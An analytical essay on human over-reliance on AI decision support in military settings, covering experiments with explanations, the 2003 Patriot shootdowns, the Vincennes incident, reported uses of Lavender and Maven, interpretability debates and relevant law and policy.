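The explanation always supported the AI's recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. In those cases, it cited two or three measurements as support, although they were ambiguous or pointed the other way. A careful reader could have noticed this by comparing the explanation with the charts.

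Two of the four groups, the one with neither aid and the one with only the background, came from the researchers' earlier experiments. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned across all four groups, and the groups may have differed in other ways. A new experiment would have to randomly assign participants to all four groups at the same time.

### Does answering first protect people?

In all the studies with advice about drones, images, bread, dates and landings except Hood's, people gave an answer before they saw the advice or its explanation. Hood's imagery analysts saw the AI's count alongside the satellite image.

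Answering before seeing the system's advice is a known technique for reducing over-reliance, but it does not guarantee that people will judge independently. In the drone study, participants who used the chatbot had answered first, yet they kept only about 11% of their right answers when the system was wrong. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most gave up their answer when a robot disagreed.

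The same people might have done even worse if they had seen the advice immediately, so these results do not show that the technique is useless. None of the experiments tested this by comparing people who answered first with people who saw the advice at the start, keeping everything else the same. Answering first may also do harm, since people who commit to a wrong answer can be slow to give it up, as many were in the hotel-review task.

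Nguyen and colleagues recommend requiring operators to match the AI's claim to a specific trend in the data before they confirm a response to an attack. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people stop and think before accepting an answer.

Srivastava and colleagues tried something similar in the Mars study, where some participants had to mark each of the six descent charts as "good", "bad" or "maybe" before making a decision. This had no significant effect on how often they agreed with wrong advice (p = 0.12), and they tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating. With 90 people divided among six groups, the study may have been too small to detect a useful effect. But the exercise made people examine charts that everyone could already see, and the weather was a better clue to the AI's failures.

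### When is an explanation worth checking?

Differences in how much effort explanations take to check, and in whether they reveal errors, could reconcile many of these results. An operator can accept the advice, check the explanation or redo the task. The explanation helps if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task and reveals errors that the operator can recognise. An explanation that does not reveal such errors may only make the advice more persuasive.

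The average gain from a check is

gain = q × d × L − c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the share of wrong advice that the check exposes, L is the cost of acting on wrong advice and c is the cost of the check. The formula ignores cases in which a check leads someone to reject good advice.

Suppose one vehicle label in 20 is wrong, and each wrong label that an analyst accepts creates an hour of extra work for other staff. An analyst who accepts every label wastes an average of three minutes of their time per label. The analyst could instead spend half a minute reading the explanation or two minutes examining the original image.

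| Check | Wrong labels exposed | Time saved per label | Time spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak explanation | 20% | 0.6 min | 0.5 min | 0.1 min |
| A good explanation | 50% | 1.5 min | 0.5 min | 1.0 min |
| The original image | 80% | 2.4 min | 2.0 min | 0.4 min |

A check using the weak explanation takes a quarter as long as one using the image, but the image is still the better choice. If the system improves until only one label in 100 is wrong, none of these checks saves time, and an analyst who considers only time will stop checking.

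The comparison changes when errors are much more serious. If each wrong label wasted ten hours instead of one, the image would save 22 minutes per label, the good explanation 14.5 and the weak explanation 5.5. The few minutes spent on the check would hardly matter. So when a mistake could kill civilians, the share of errors that an explanation exposes should matter more than how quickly an operator can read it. A tired operator with a long queue may still choose the quick check, because it saves them time and someone else would suffer the harm from a mistake.

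The account fits the drone study well. The explanations described how the model had reached its verdict, which did not help participants recognise a false one, so they accepted more verdicts without catching more mistakes. The account also fits the Mars experiments with background information, where the weather was easy to see and revealed the AI's weakness. It fits the hotel-review task too, where highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice but not resist bad advice.

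Expertise should matter too, because an operator has to recognise an error once the explanation exposes it. Ahn and colleagues cite supporting research by Wang and Yin, who tested four kinds of explanation. None helped people with little knowledge of the subject match their trust to the AI's accuracy, but two helped slightly among people who knew more.

The one-sentence explanations in the Mars task fit this pattern less well. They took seconds to read, and when the AI was wrong they cited the evidence that could have exposed the mistake. Yet people who received them over-relied on the AI more than people with the background information did. Participants may not have known the charts well enough to see the contradiction, or reading an argument for a conclusion may have discouraged them from looking for one.

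The bread experiment fits the account even less well. The steps were easy to follow and the advice was good, so the account predicts that people would either confirm the advice or find it more persuasive. Instead, they rejected it more often. Evidently, an explanation can also make a task look easier than it is and lead people to trust their own judgement when they should not. The formula could include the harm from rejecting good advice, but it still would not predict when people will do so.

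Hood's result poses a different problem for the account, because his analysts became more accurate with a table that could not show them which cars the AI had miscounted. The account can explain this only if analysts saw from the models' disagreement that the recommended count was unreliable, which Hood did not test. Researchers could test it by showing some analysts only the range of the six counts and others only the statistics. If the range alone improved accuracy, seeing the uncertainty in the count would have helped the analysts more than an explanation of the model.

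## What do wartime cases add to the experiments?

Participants in the experiments could reject any advice they doubted, whereas operators in war also follow rules about when to fire. Engineers, trainers and commanders make many of the choices that determine how far operators rely on a machine, and official inquiries into two older incidents describe such choices in detail. Too much trust in a machine is only part of the explanation for the Patriot losses of 2003, although people often cite them as a case of it. It is largely mistaken to cite the USS Vincennes's destruction of an airliner in 1988, as people often do, as a case of rejecting a machine that was right. Public claims about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran rest mostly on journalists' sources and support fewer conclusions.

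### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members.

The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

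The crew followed wrong advice, which makes this a commission error. But most of the contributory factors that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry identified were outside the crew's control:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
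- The battery did not have the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew nevertheless complied with the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles. US Central Command also concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

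In a second incident that spring, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and US forces shot it down, killing the pilot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. The finding that the crew who shot down the Tornado followed the rules does not automatically apply to these operators.

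When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, contrasted nine engagements of enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so the same two mistakes made up 18% of them.

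The figures also combine different types of target. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and none was against a real anti-radiation missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado could therefore learn little from Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles about whether to believe the symbol on their screen.

Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the losses after a general complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". He found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify objects, but this information had not reached operator training. Crews practised routines and could still believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Skitka's students, by contrast, had at least heard that their aid could give faulty directives.

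Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army as a whole relied on Patriot more than its test results justified. It is harder to say whether the individual soldiers were biased, because they did not have those results and had learned to trust the system.

### What Aegis showed the crew of the Vincennes

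On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

The official inquiry contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that people had to make that judgement. The system's sensor data were accurate but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

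| | Ship's recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | No automatic identification | Iranian F-14 fighter |
| IFF signal | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Rapid descent |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Leaving the route to attack |

The "F-14" label on the crew's displays was one operator's conclusion. He had set his IFF equipment to listen for replies from around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, and this setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The equipment picked up a brief Mode II signal, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried the signal further than normal. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced an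 F-14, and the crew entered that identification into Aegis.

The Mode III signal did not establish that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also transmitted it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A sailor checked the flight schedule but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the airliner was late.

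The altitude error is more puzzling. One operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although the read-out at his station would have shown it climbing. The air defence officer passed this on to the captain without looking at his own read-out. The captain was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the large screen he used could not show altitude in real time.

The Vincennes case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because Aegis gave no advice about the aircraft's identity for the crew to reject. The crew overlooked correct measurements and gave too much weight to one machine reading, the Mode II signal. That signal may have been genuine, but it did not come from the aircraft. A clear indication of whether the aircraft was climbing, which Crowe suggested adding to the large screen, would have been more useful than an explanation of how Aegis worked.

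### Time, rank and blame

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. Some experiments also set tight deadlines, but their participants did not have to follow a gun battle while subordinates shouted reports.

The US Department of Defense inquiry brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the witnesses' memories differed so much from the recorded data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, accepted their explanation that fatigue, stress and combat had affected the operator who reported a descent. The two experts suggested that he had already decided the aircraft was an attacker, so his mind might have rejected readings that did not fit, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". They formed this interpretation after the event, and it cannot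 establish what the operator saw.

Waiting helps only when better information is likely to arrive and someone can notice it. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. The range and altitude reports he received were correct at first, but once the aircraft was within about 15 miles, he began receiving false reports that it was descending. For the Patriot crew, by contrast, a delay would probably have produced a better classification.

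Rank also affected what people checked. The air-defence officer said he had "no reason to doubt" the operators who reported the descent. Three other members of the watch supported the report, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were only repeating the first person's mistaken reading, their support added no evidence. Most experiments cannot capture how people influence each other's judgments in this way, because each participant judges alone.

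Senior officers disagreed about whether the air-defence officer should have checked. Crist issued him a letter of censure for not making sure that his information was accurate. Crowe thought that officers in combat had to rely on their teams and could not double-check every report, and the defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw the letter. An officer might reasonably conclude from this that passing on a subordinate's report is safe, even when the report is wrong.

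The Navy had also revised its rules after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, to emphasise that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. The Vincennes's crew first classified the airliner as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it the same way even if nobody had called it an F-14. If he was right, correcting the F-14 label would not have changed the decision, because the rules already covered how to treat an unidentified aircraft.

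### When a rule tells people to accept an output

Requiring people to leave a decision to a machine can be sensible. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The flight manual requires them to stay "out of the loop" during the catapult launch while monitoring it closely, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than a pilot can. A pilot who keeps both hands off the controls is following a well-founded procedure, not showing automation bias.

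The same behaviour can do harm if the rule is bad. Suppose a system scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and a commander orders analysts to nominate everyone above a certain score. At first the list contains 100 names, 95 of them correct. The commander then lowers the threshold, which adds 200 names, 150 of them correct. An analyst who nominates everyone on the list makes five mistakes under the first threshold and 55 under the second, without trusting the system any more.

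Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, generally treating automation bias as a human error except where procedures instruct operators to carry out a system's recommendations without thinking critically. One way to tell bias from obedience would be to give analysts permission to reject weak recommendations. If they began to do so, the earlier rule was probably responsible for their acceptance. If they still accepted weak recommendations despite having the time and evidence to reject them, bias would be a better explanation.

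A quota can have much the same effect as a low threshold. An analyst who must nominate 50 targets by evening but has found only 30 convincing ones has to accept 20 doubtful ones or miss the quota. This pressure would be absent from an experiment that pays people for accuracy. Air-defence crews do not normally face it either, because they respond to whatever appears on the radar.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

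The best-known claims about AI-assisted targeting concern Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify people with possible links to Hamas and other armed groups. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) summarises reports by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. The outlets reported that Lavender recommended at least 37,000 people as potential targets in the first six weeks of the war and was about 90% accurate. They also reported that reviewers spent only about 20 seconds on some targets.

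The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently. According to Andersin, the military also says that a commander makes the final decision to approve an attack. These statements describe what the military's procedures require, but they are not evidence of how long people spent on each target.

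Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin in 2024, write that the claim about decisions in seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and so to Israel's rules of engagement. This explanation shifts responsibility from analysts to commanders, but it doesn't rule out hasty reviews, because commanders could have set a low confidence threshold and also left analysts little time to check the results.

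Reviewers probably didn't have to hurry just because there were so many names. Over six weeks, 37,000 names is about 880 a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could review a day's names in about five hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 37 people on eight-hour shifts, a feasible number for a large army at war. If the reviews did take 20 seconds, the more likely reason is how the military assigned staff, set deadlines or defined the task.

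The reported accuracy is just as hard to interpret. If it applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. But it is unclear how anyone established who belonged to an armed group, and being listed did not necessarily lead to an attack. Andersin warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on the reported Israeli cases in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* to argue that AI decision-support systems can constrain human involvement because they help identify, select and nominate targets. A reviewer may be free to reject each name but have no say in who appears on the list. This would limit the reviewer's influence even if they had unlimited time and no automation bias.

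### Maven in the war with Iran

Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026, relying on reporting by Manson, that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in that year's war with Iran. Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders within minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before. Kahn and colleagues call decision-support systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

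They also report that before 2026, units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. This suggests that Maven greatly reduces the labour needed, but it also means that far fewer people handle each target, and some of the staff it replaced may have caught mistakes while doing other work.

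Targeting can become much faster even if commanders review each target as carefully as before. Suppose information used to take ten hours to reach a commander, who then considered it for ten minutes. If software cuts the ten hours to five minutes, the whole process becomes about 40 times faster, and the commander can still take ten minutes. But if 100 targets now arrive every day, one commander would need nearly 17 hours to spend ten minutes on each. A high number of targets per reviewer is therefore a better reason for concern than speed.

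To judge whether commanders relied on Maven appropriately, an investigator would need to know which recommendations they rejected, which recommendations were wrong and what evidence the commanders had seen, none of which can be inferred from the total number of strikes.

The main claims about Lavender and Maven differ in how well anyone has supported them.

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Lavender recommended at least 37,000 people in six weeks | Sourced reporting |
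| Reviews of some targets took about 20 seconds | Sourced reporting, which the Israeli military disputes |
| Israeli commanders make the final decision | Official statement |
| Commanders' thresholds explain how Israel used Lavender | Inference by Kahn and colleagues from later reporting |
| Maven brought information to US commanders in minutes | Sourced reporting, which Kahn and colleagues cite |
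| Decision support was key to striking thousands of Iranian targets | Inference by Kahn and colleagues from that reporting |
| Operators approved targets because of automation bias | Inference, with no published comparison to test it |

### What people would have done without the machine

Inquiries usually follow a disaster, so they reveal little about the mistakes that people caught. Hawley's 11 Patriot engagements include only occasions when US units fired. If Patriot misclassified just two friendly aircraft, crews followed its wrong advice every time. If it misclassified 50 and crews held fire on 48, they rejected 96% of its wrong advice. Both possibilities fit the record of two losses, so that record can't show how readily crews followed false alarms.

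It is also hard to know what would have happened without the machine. The Tornado is one of the clearer cases. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's role in that war was limited to missile defence and defending itself against anti-radiation missiles. Without the false symbol, the crew would probably have had no reason to fire. But without Patriot's automation, crews might have failed to stop some of the nine ballistic missiles, so the two losses alone cannot show that the Army would have been better off without it.

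Even the officials who reviewed the same evidence on the Vincennes disagreed. Crowe thought the report of a descent was unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The system's effect is even harder to judge in Gaza and Iran, because nobody outside the armed forces knows which targets staff would have found by themselves, or which of the system's targets they would have rejected if a person had proposed them. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that it is hard to establish a system's exact role in a particular use of force without privileged access.

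These gaps make it difficult to compare the reports from Gaza with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI system. The press reports may be wrong, or the people in the experiment may have differed from Lavender's reviewers. But the same officer could also be averse to AI-generated intelligence in a survey and quickly approve strikes based on it in war.

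Suppose an officer deciding alone would approve a strike if human analysts were 75% confident in the target, but would require 85% confidence from an AI system. In a survey, this officer rejects an AI recommendation with 80% confidence and approves an identical one from human analysts. In war, a commander sets the threshold at 70% for both sources and asks the officer only to confirm that each target meets it. The officer now approves both, because comparing 80% with 70% takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

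## Should armed forces require interpretable models, and what else corrects reliance?

An explanation is of little use to an officer whose only job is to confirm that a score is above a threshold. Requiring interpretable models would therefore not address some causes of poor reliance, and for image recognition it could rule out the most accurate systems. Writers who disagree about this requirement differ mainly on who needs to understand a system and whether good test results can replace understanding.

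Their arguments look different depending on the task. Suppose one system marks armoured vehicles in drone images, and engineers have tested it on 4,000 images with known answers. Suppose another recommends that an army corps leave its supply lines and attack from an unexpected direction, a plan with no track record.

### Engineers or operators?

Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Lindelauf and Meerveld propose a weaker requirement, audits that would let government experts examine a commercial system, though operators might still see only its output. They argue that companies tend to sell prototypes and concepts rather than finished systems, so armed forces need their own experts to find out how a model performs when conditions change and what kind of explanation its users could follow. They would rather deploy systems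 slowly, even if other states might get ahead.

An audit could reveal that all the vehicle detector's training images came from one desert, which no operator could work out from the screen. Auditors of the campaign planner could learn what data and goals it was given, but they still would not know whether its plan would work.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. Operators need to predict when it will fail, and they can learn to do this without knowing why it fails. In combat, he adds, a short explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, while a full one may take more time and technical training than the operator has. Commanders may also assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, and so cut the training operators need on that model.

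The experiment with drone-network alerts supports part of his argument, because explanations led people to accept more verdicts without catching more mistakes. The Patriot example also supports part of it, because crews needed to know about the errors found in tests more than they needed an explanation of the software's calculations.

However, Wood's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for decision support. Nobody reads an explanation during an autonomous weapon's attack, but a targeting analyst may have minutes or hours to read one. Operators can also benefit from a readable model if it has few inputs and they can check them. In the air-track example, the operator could tell from the points score to ask about a missing flight plan, but could not have learned this from a record of past accuracy.

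### Learning a system's behaviour

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), the same philosopher proposes that operators learn to predict an opaque system as handlers learn to predict a military dog. A handler can't inspect the dog's reasoning but knows from long experience what is likely to make it misbehave. Operators would take part in the system's training, see the data it learns from and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick it. They would also help engineers diagnose failures after a mission. In the field, they would be responsible for what the system does and would have to stop a strike they judged too dangerous.

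Trying to trick the vehicle detector is a practical way to learn about it. If it is wrong on 3% of ordinary images, an operator who looks at 100 of them will see about three mistakes. An operator who tests it on photographs of vehicles under nets, in smoke and beside decoys could see many more in an afternoon, and would learn what the mistakes have in common.

The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood points out himself. A networked system can repeat one mistake across many platforms, and an enemy can corrupt its training data. He also accepts that familiarity may lead handlers to trust a system without being able to predict its behavior accurately, unless they have some technical knowledge. Soldiers can become too attached to machines, and he cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

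After a software update, the handler's instincts may also no longer fit the model. Familiarity could make people less watchful, as steady automation did in Parasuraman's flight simulator. Wood sketches the idea without testing it, and says that only research on real teams can settle whether explanations would help or hinder handlers.

Handlers of the campaign planner would have much less to learn from. They could watch it play hundreds of wargames, but they would be learning how it behaves under the wargame's rules.

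### When test results are enough

Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses this example to argue that people can justify trust in a model by running it, without examining its internal workings. He is writing about AI in general, not military systems.

His method begins with a "contract", which specifies the task, the kind of data and what counts as success. The question is then how large this probability is:

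P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Evaluators can measure the model's performance directly if they have many examples from the conditions in the contract. Otherwise, they have to infer it from related evidence, which is less reliable. Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is enough to evaluate it. Reading its internal steps without running it is often not enough, just as programmers test complex software even when they can read all the code.

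The vehicle detector suits this approach if the contract is narrow enough. Suppose the detector was wrong on 120 of its 4,000 test images, and engineers group the images by lighting conditions.

| Test images | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 in daylight | 80 | 2.1% | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| 200 at dusk | 40 | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| All 4,000 | 120 | 3.0% | 2.5% to 3.5% |

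An operator who knows only that the detector is 97% accurate will expect one mistake in 33 images, but at dusk it will make one in five. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where they perform well and badly. They note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

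The table doesn't cover decoys that the enemy has not yet introduced. Shen accepts that interpretability is useful here, because someone who understands a model can predict some of its failures with little or no data. An engineer who knows that a detector depends on engine heat can guess that a heated decoy will fool it before anyone has collected test images. The engineer would still need to test the guess, but would know what to test first.

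Good test scores are a weaker basis for trust when the test doesn't match the model's intended use. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) suggests that commanders treat language models like junior lieutenants, who must earn trust through "measurable, field-tested performance under pressure", but he compares models using weighted scores from TrustLLM, a general evaluation suite. In Shen's terms, those scores are only indirect evidence of how a model would perform in a headquarters under attack.

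It may also be hard to say what the contract is for a language model. Probasco and colleagues criticise early demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests plans and sends commands to vehicles. Operators are likely to use such an assistant for tasks nobody has tested it on unless its limits are clear.

### Advice with no track record

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that commanders who insist on understanding AI advice may miss the best advice. Hill teaches at the US Army War College and Blair is an Army officer. They reason that systems that learn by playing against themselves can find strategies people would not consider, and that the more inventive a strategy is, the harder it is to explain. Their main example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal.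 Any reason such a system gave might be a plausible story unconnected to its calculations.

They compare the commander's position to William Sherman's in the American Civil War. In 1863, Ulysses Grant decided to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the city fell.

Neither example shows that a commander should follow advice that makes no sense to them. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can try unusual moves in a huge number of games. A foolish plan may look as strange as a brilliant one, and Grant's plan became a famous example because it worked. Sherman also knew what Grant intended and, as Hill and Blair write, knew and trusted him from experience.

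A new strategic system has no comparable record, and a few successes would not give it one. If each recommendation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A system that is right only one time in ten still has a 10% chance of being right the first time. Establishing with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and no commander will see that many comparable campaigns.

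Simulations cannot easily fill the gap. Probasco and colleagues cite a review that found few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. They recommend extra scrutiny for any system that predicts how people will act in a conflict.

Hill and Blair propose cross-checks between several independently developed AI systems instead of explanations. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems agreed, and disagreement would prompt people to investigate. Hill and Blair take the idea from field artillery, where crews fire only if separately calculated firing solutions match.

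The value of agreement between vehicle detectors depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors classify vehicles as "military" or "civilian", and each is wrong on 10% of them.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Detectors agree | 82% | 92% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 18% | 8% |

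Detectors that learned from the same images may resemble the right-hand column, where the detectors agree more often but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

Cross-checks are a poor fit for the campaign plan. Artillery crews calculate one correct answer, whereas two very different plans could both succeed. Systems are also more likely to agree on a conventional plan than on a highly original one, so the check could remove the inventive advice that Hill and Blair want commanders to receive.

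Staff can still examine the plan without knowing how the system found it. They can calculate how much fuel the corps would need, check whether the bridges would carry its tanks, and work out what would happen if the enemy did not move as expected. A commander would want the same checks on a plan from a human officer. These checks cannot remove the uncertainty about the enemy, but they are a better basis for a decision than the system's explanation of how it found the plan.

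### Binding law and voluntary commitments

No general rule of international law requires a military AI model to be interpretable. The most relevant binding duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, applies this duty to AI decision support. Wolf thinks it is probably also part of customary law, which would bind the United States and Israel even though neither has ratified the Protocol. Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

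These duties concern the target rather than the model. An analyst using an opaque detector could comply by checking the vehicle with another sensor. Accepting a score unchecked could breach the duties even if the score is fully interpretable.

Wolf argues that verification should begin before an operator sees any recommendation. A force first decides which groups it may lawfully attack, then chooses how to sort people into those groups and which features to use. An interpretable model could help at that stage, because lawyers could read the features and object to them.

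The disputed *+972 Magazine* report on Lavender shows why the earlier stages matter. According to Wolf's summary, the system reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100, and reviewers checked only that the people above the threshold were male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. If the report is accurate, that check could not catch any civilian man the system had wrongly listed. Better features or a higher threshold might have kept some of those men off the list.

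Negotiations on autonomous weapons may produce new rules, but these may not cover decision support. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that needs a person to approve each strike seems to fall outside that description. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed on a later text in September 2026. The experts did not decide whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

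In November, a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in October.

The most direct commitment on reliance is in the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes explainability and traceability among its principles of responsible use.

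The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how engineers developed it. Wood, who quotes the directive, notes that it does not explain how they should acquire that understanding. *Through a Glass, Darkly* also finds no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand AI systems. One force could therefore brief its operators for an hour and another train them for a year, and both could claim to have met the standard.

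| Text | Legal force | Main requirement | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binding on parties, and probably customary law | Do everything feasible to verify targets | Yes, when used to plan or decide on attacks |
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Still under development | Probably not, if a person approves each strike |
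| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Train people to understand limits and reduce automation bias | Yes |
| NATO principles | Policy commitment | Explainability and traceability | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal US policy | Appropriate understanding by relevant personnel | Only as part of a weapon system with autonomous functions |

### Practical measures and their costs

Armed forces can also try to correct operators' reliance directly, whether or not the model is interpretable. The military experiments described so far tested only one of the five measures below, and only in part.

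| Measure | How it could help | Closest evidence | Test on military users | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing test results for current conditions | Tells operators when to doubt the system | Civilians who saw the weather in the Mars task followed less wrong advice | Partial: cadets read a general claim about testing | Seconds per case, after lengthy testing |
| Training with deliberate errors | Teaches operators to recognise failures | Students who learned about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives | None found | None in operations, but more training time |
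| Recording a judgement first | Keeps the advice from shaping the first answer | No direct comparison with seeing the advice at once | None found: cadets all answered first | The time for a full unaided judgement |
| Time and authority to refuse | Lets operators act on their doubts | Inquiries and crisis simulations | No controlled test found | The length of the delay |
| Logging both kinds of error | Shows whether people follow too much or too little advice | Feedback changed civilians' reliance more than their accuracy | None found | Seconds per case, plus later investigation |

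Showing operators test results works only if the results are specific and true. The West Point cadets followed advice from "tested" sources more often, although those sources were no more accurate. A line on the screen such as "at dusk, wrong on 40 of 200 test images" would give an operator a reason to look again at a particular label. It would take a second or two to read, but nobody knows whether operators would use it well.

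Deliberate errors in training could make operators too suspicious. If the detector is wrong 3% of the time, an instructor might raise the rate to 20% so that trainees see enough mistakes to learn from. Trainees would then need to know the real rate, or they might reject good advice in the field. They should also learn why the mistakes happen. In the experiment similar to Dzindolet's, knowing why the aid made mistakes kept people from distrusting it when it outperformed them.

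The time added by recording a judgement before seeing the system's output depends on how long the task takes without help. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to assess an image alone and half a minute to check the system's label. The analyst can process 120 images an hour by only checking labels, but 24 by assessing every image independently first. If the software initially hides the label on a random tenth of the images, the average time is 42 seconds and the analyst can process about 86 an hour. This sample would show how often the analyst abandons a correct answer after seeing the label, though it would not directly prevent this on the other images. An air-defence crew with less than a minute to decide may not have time even for occasional independent judgements.

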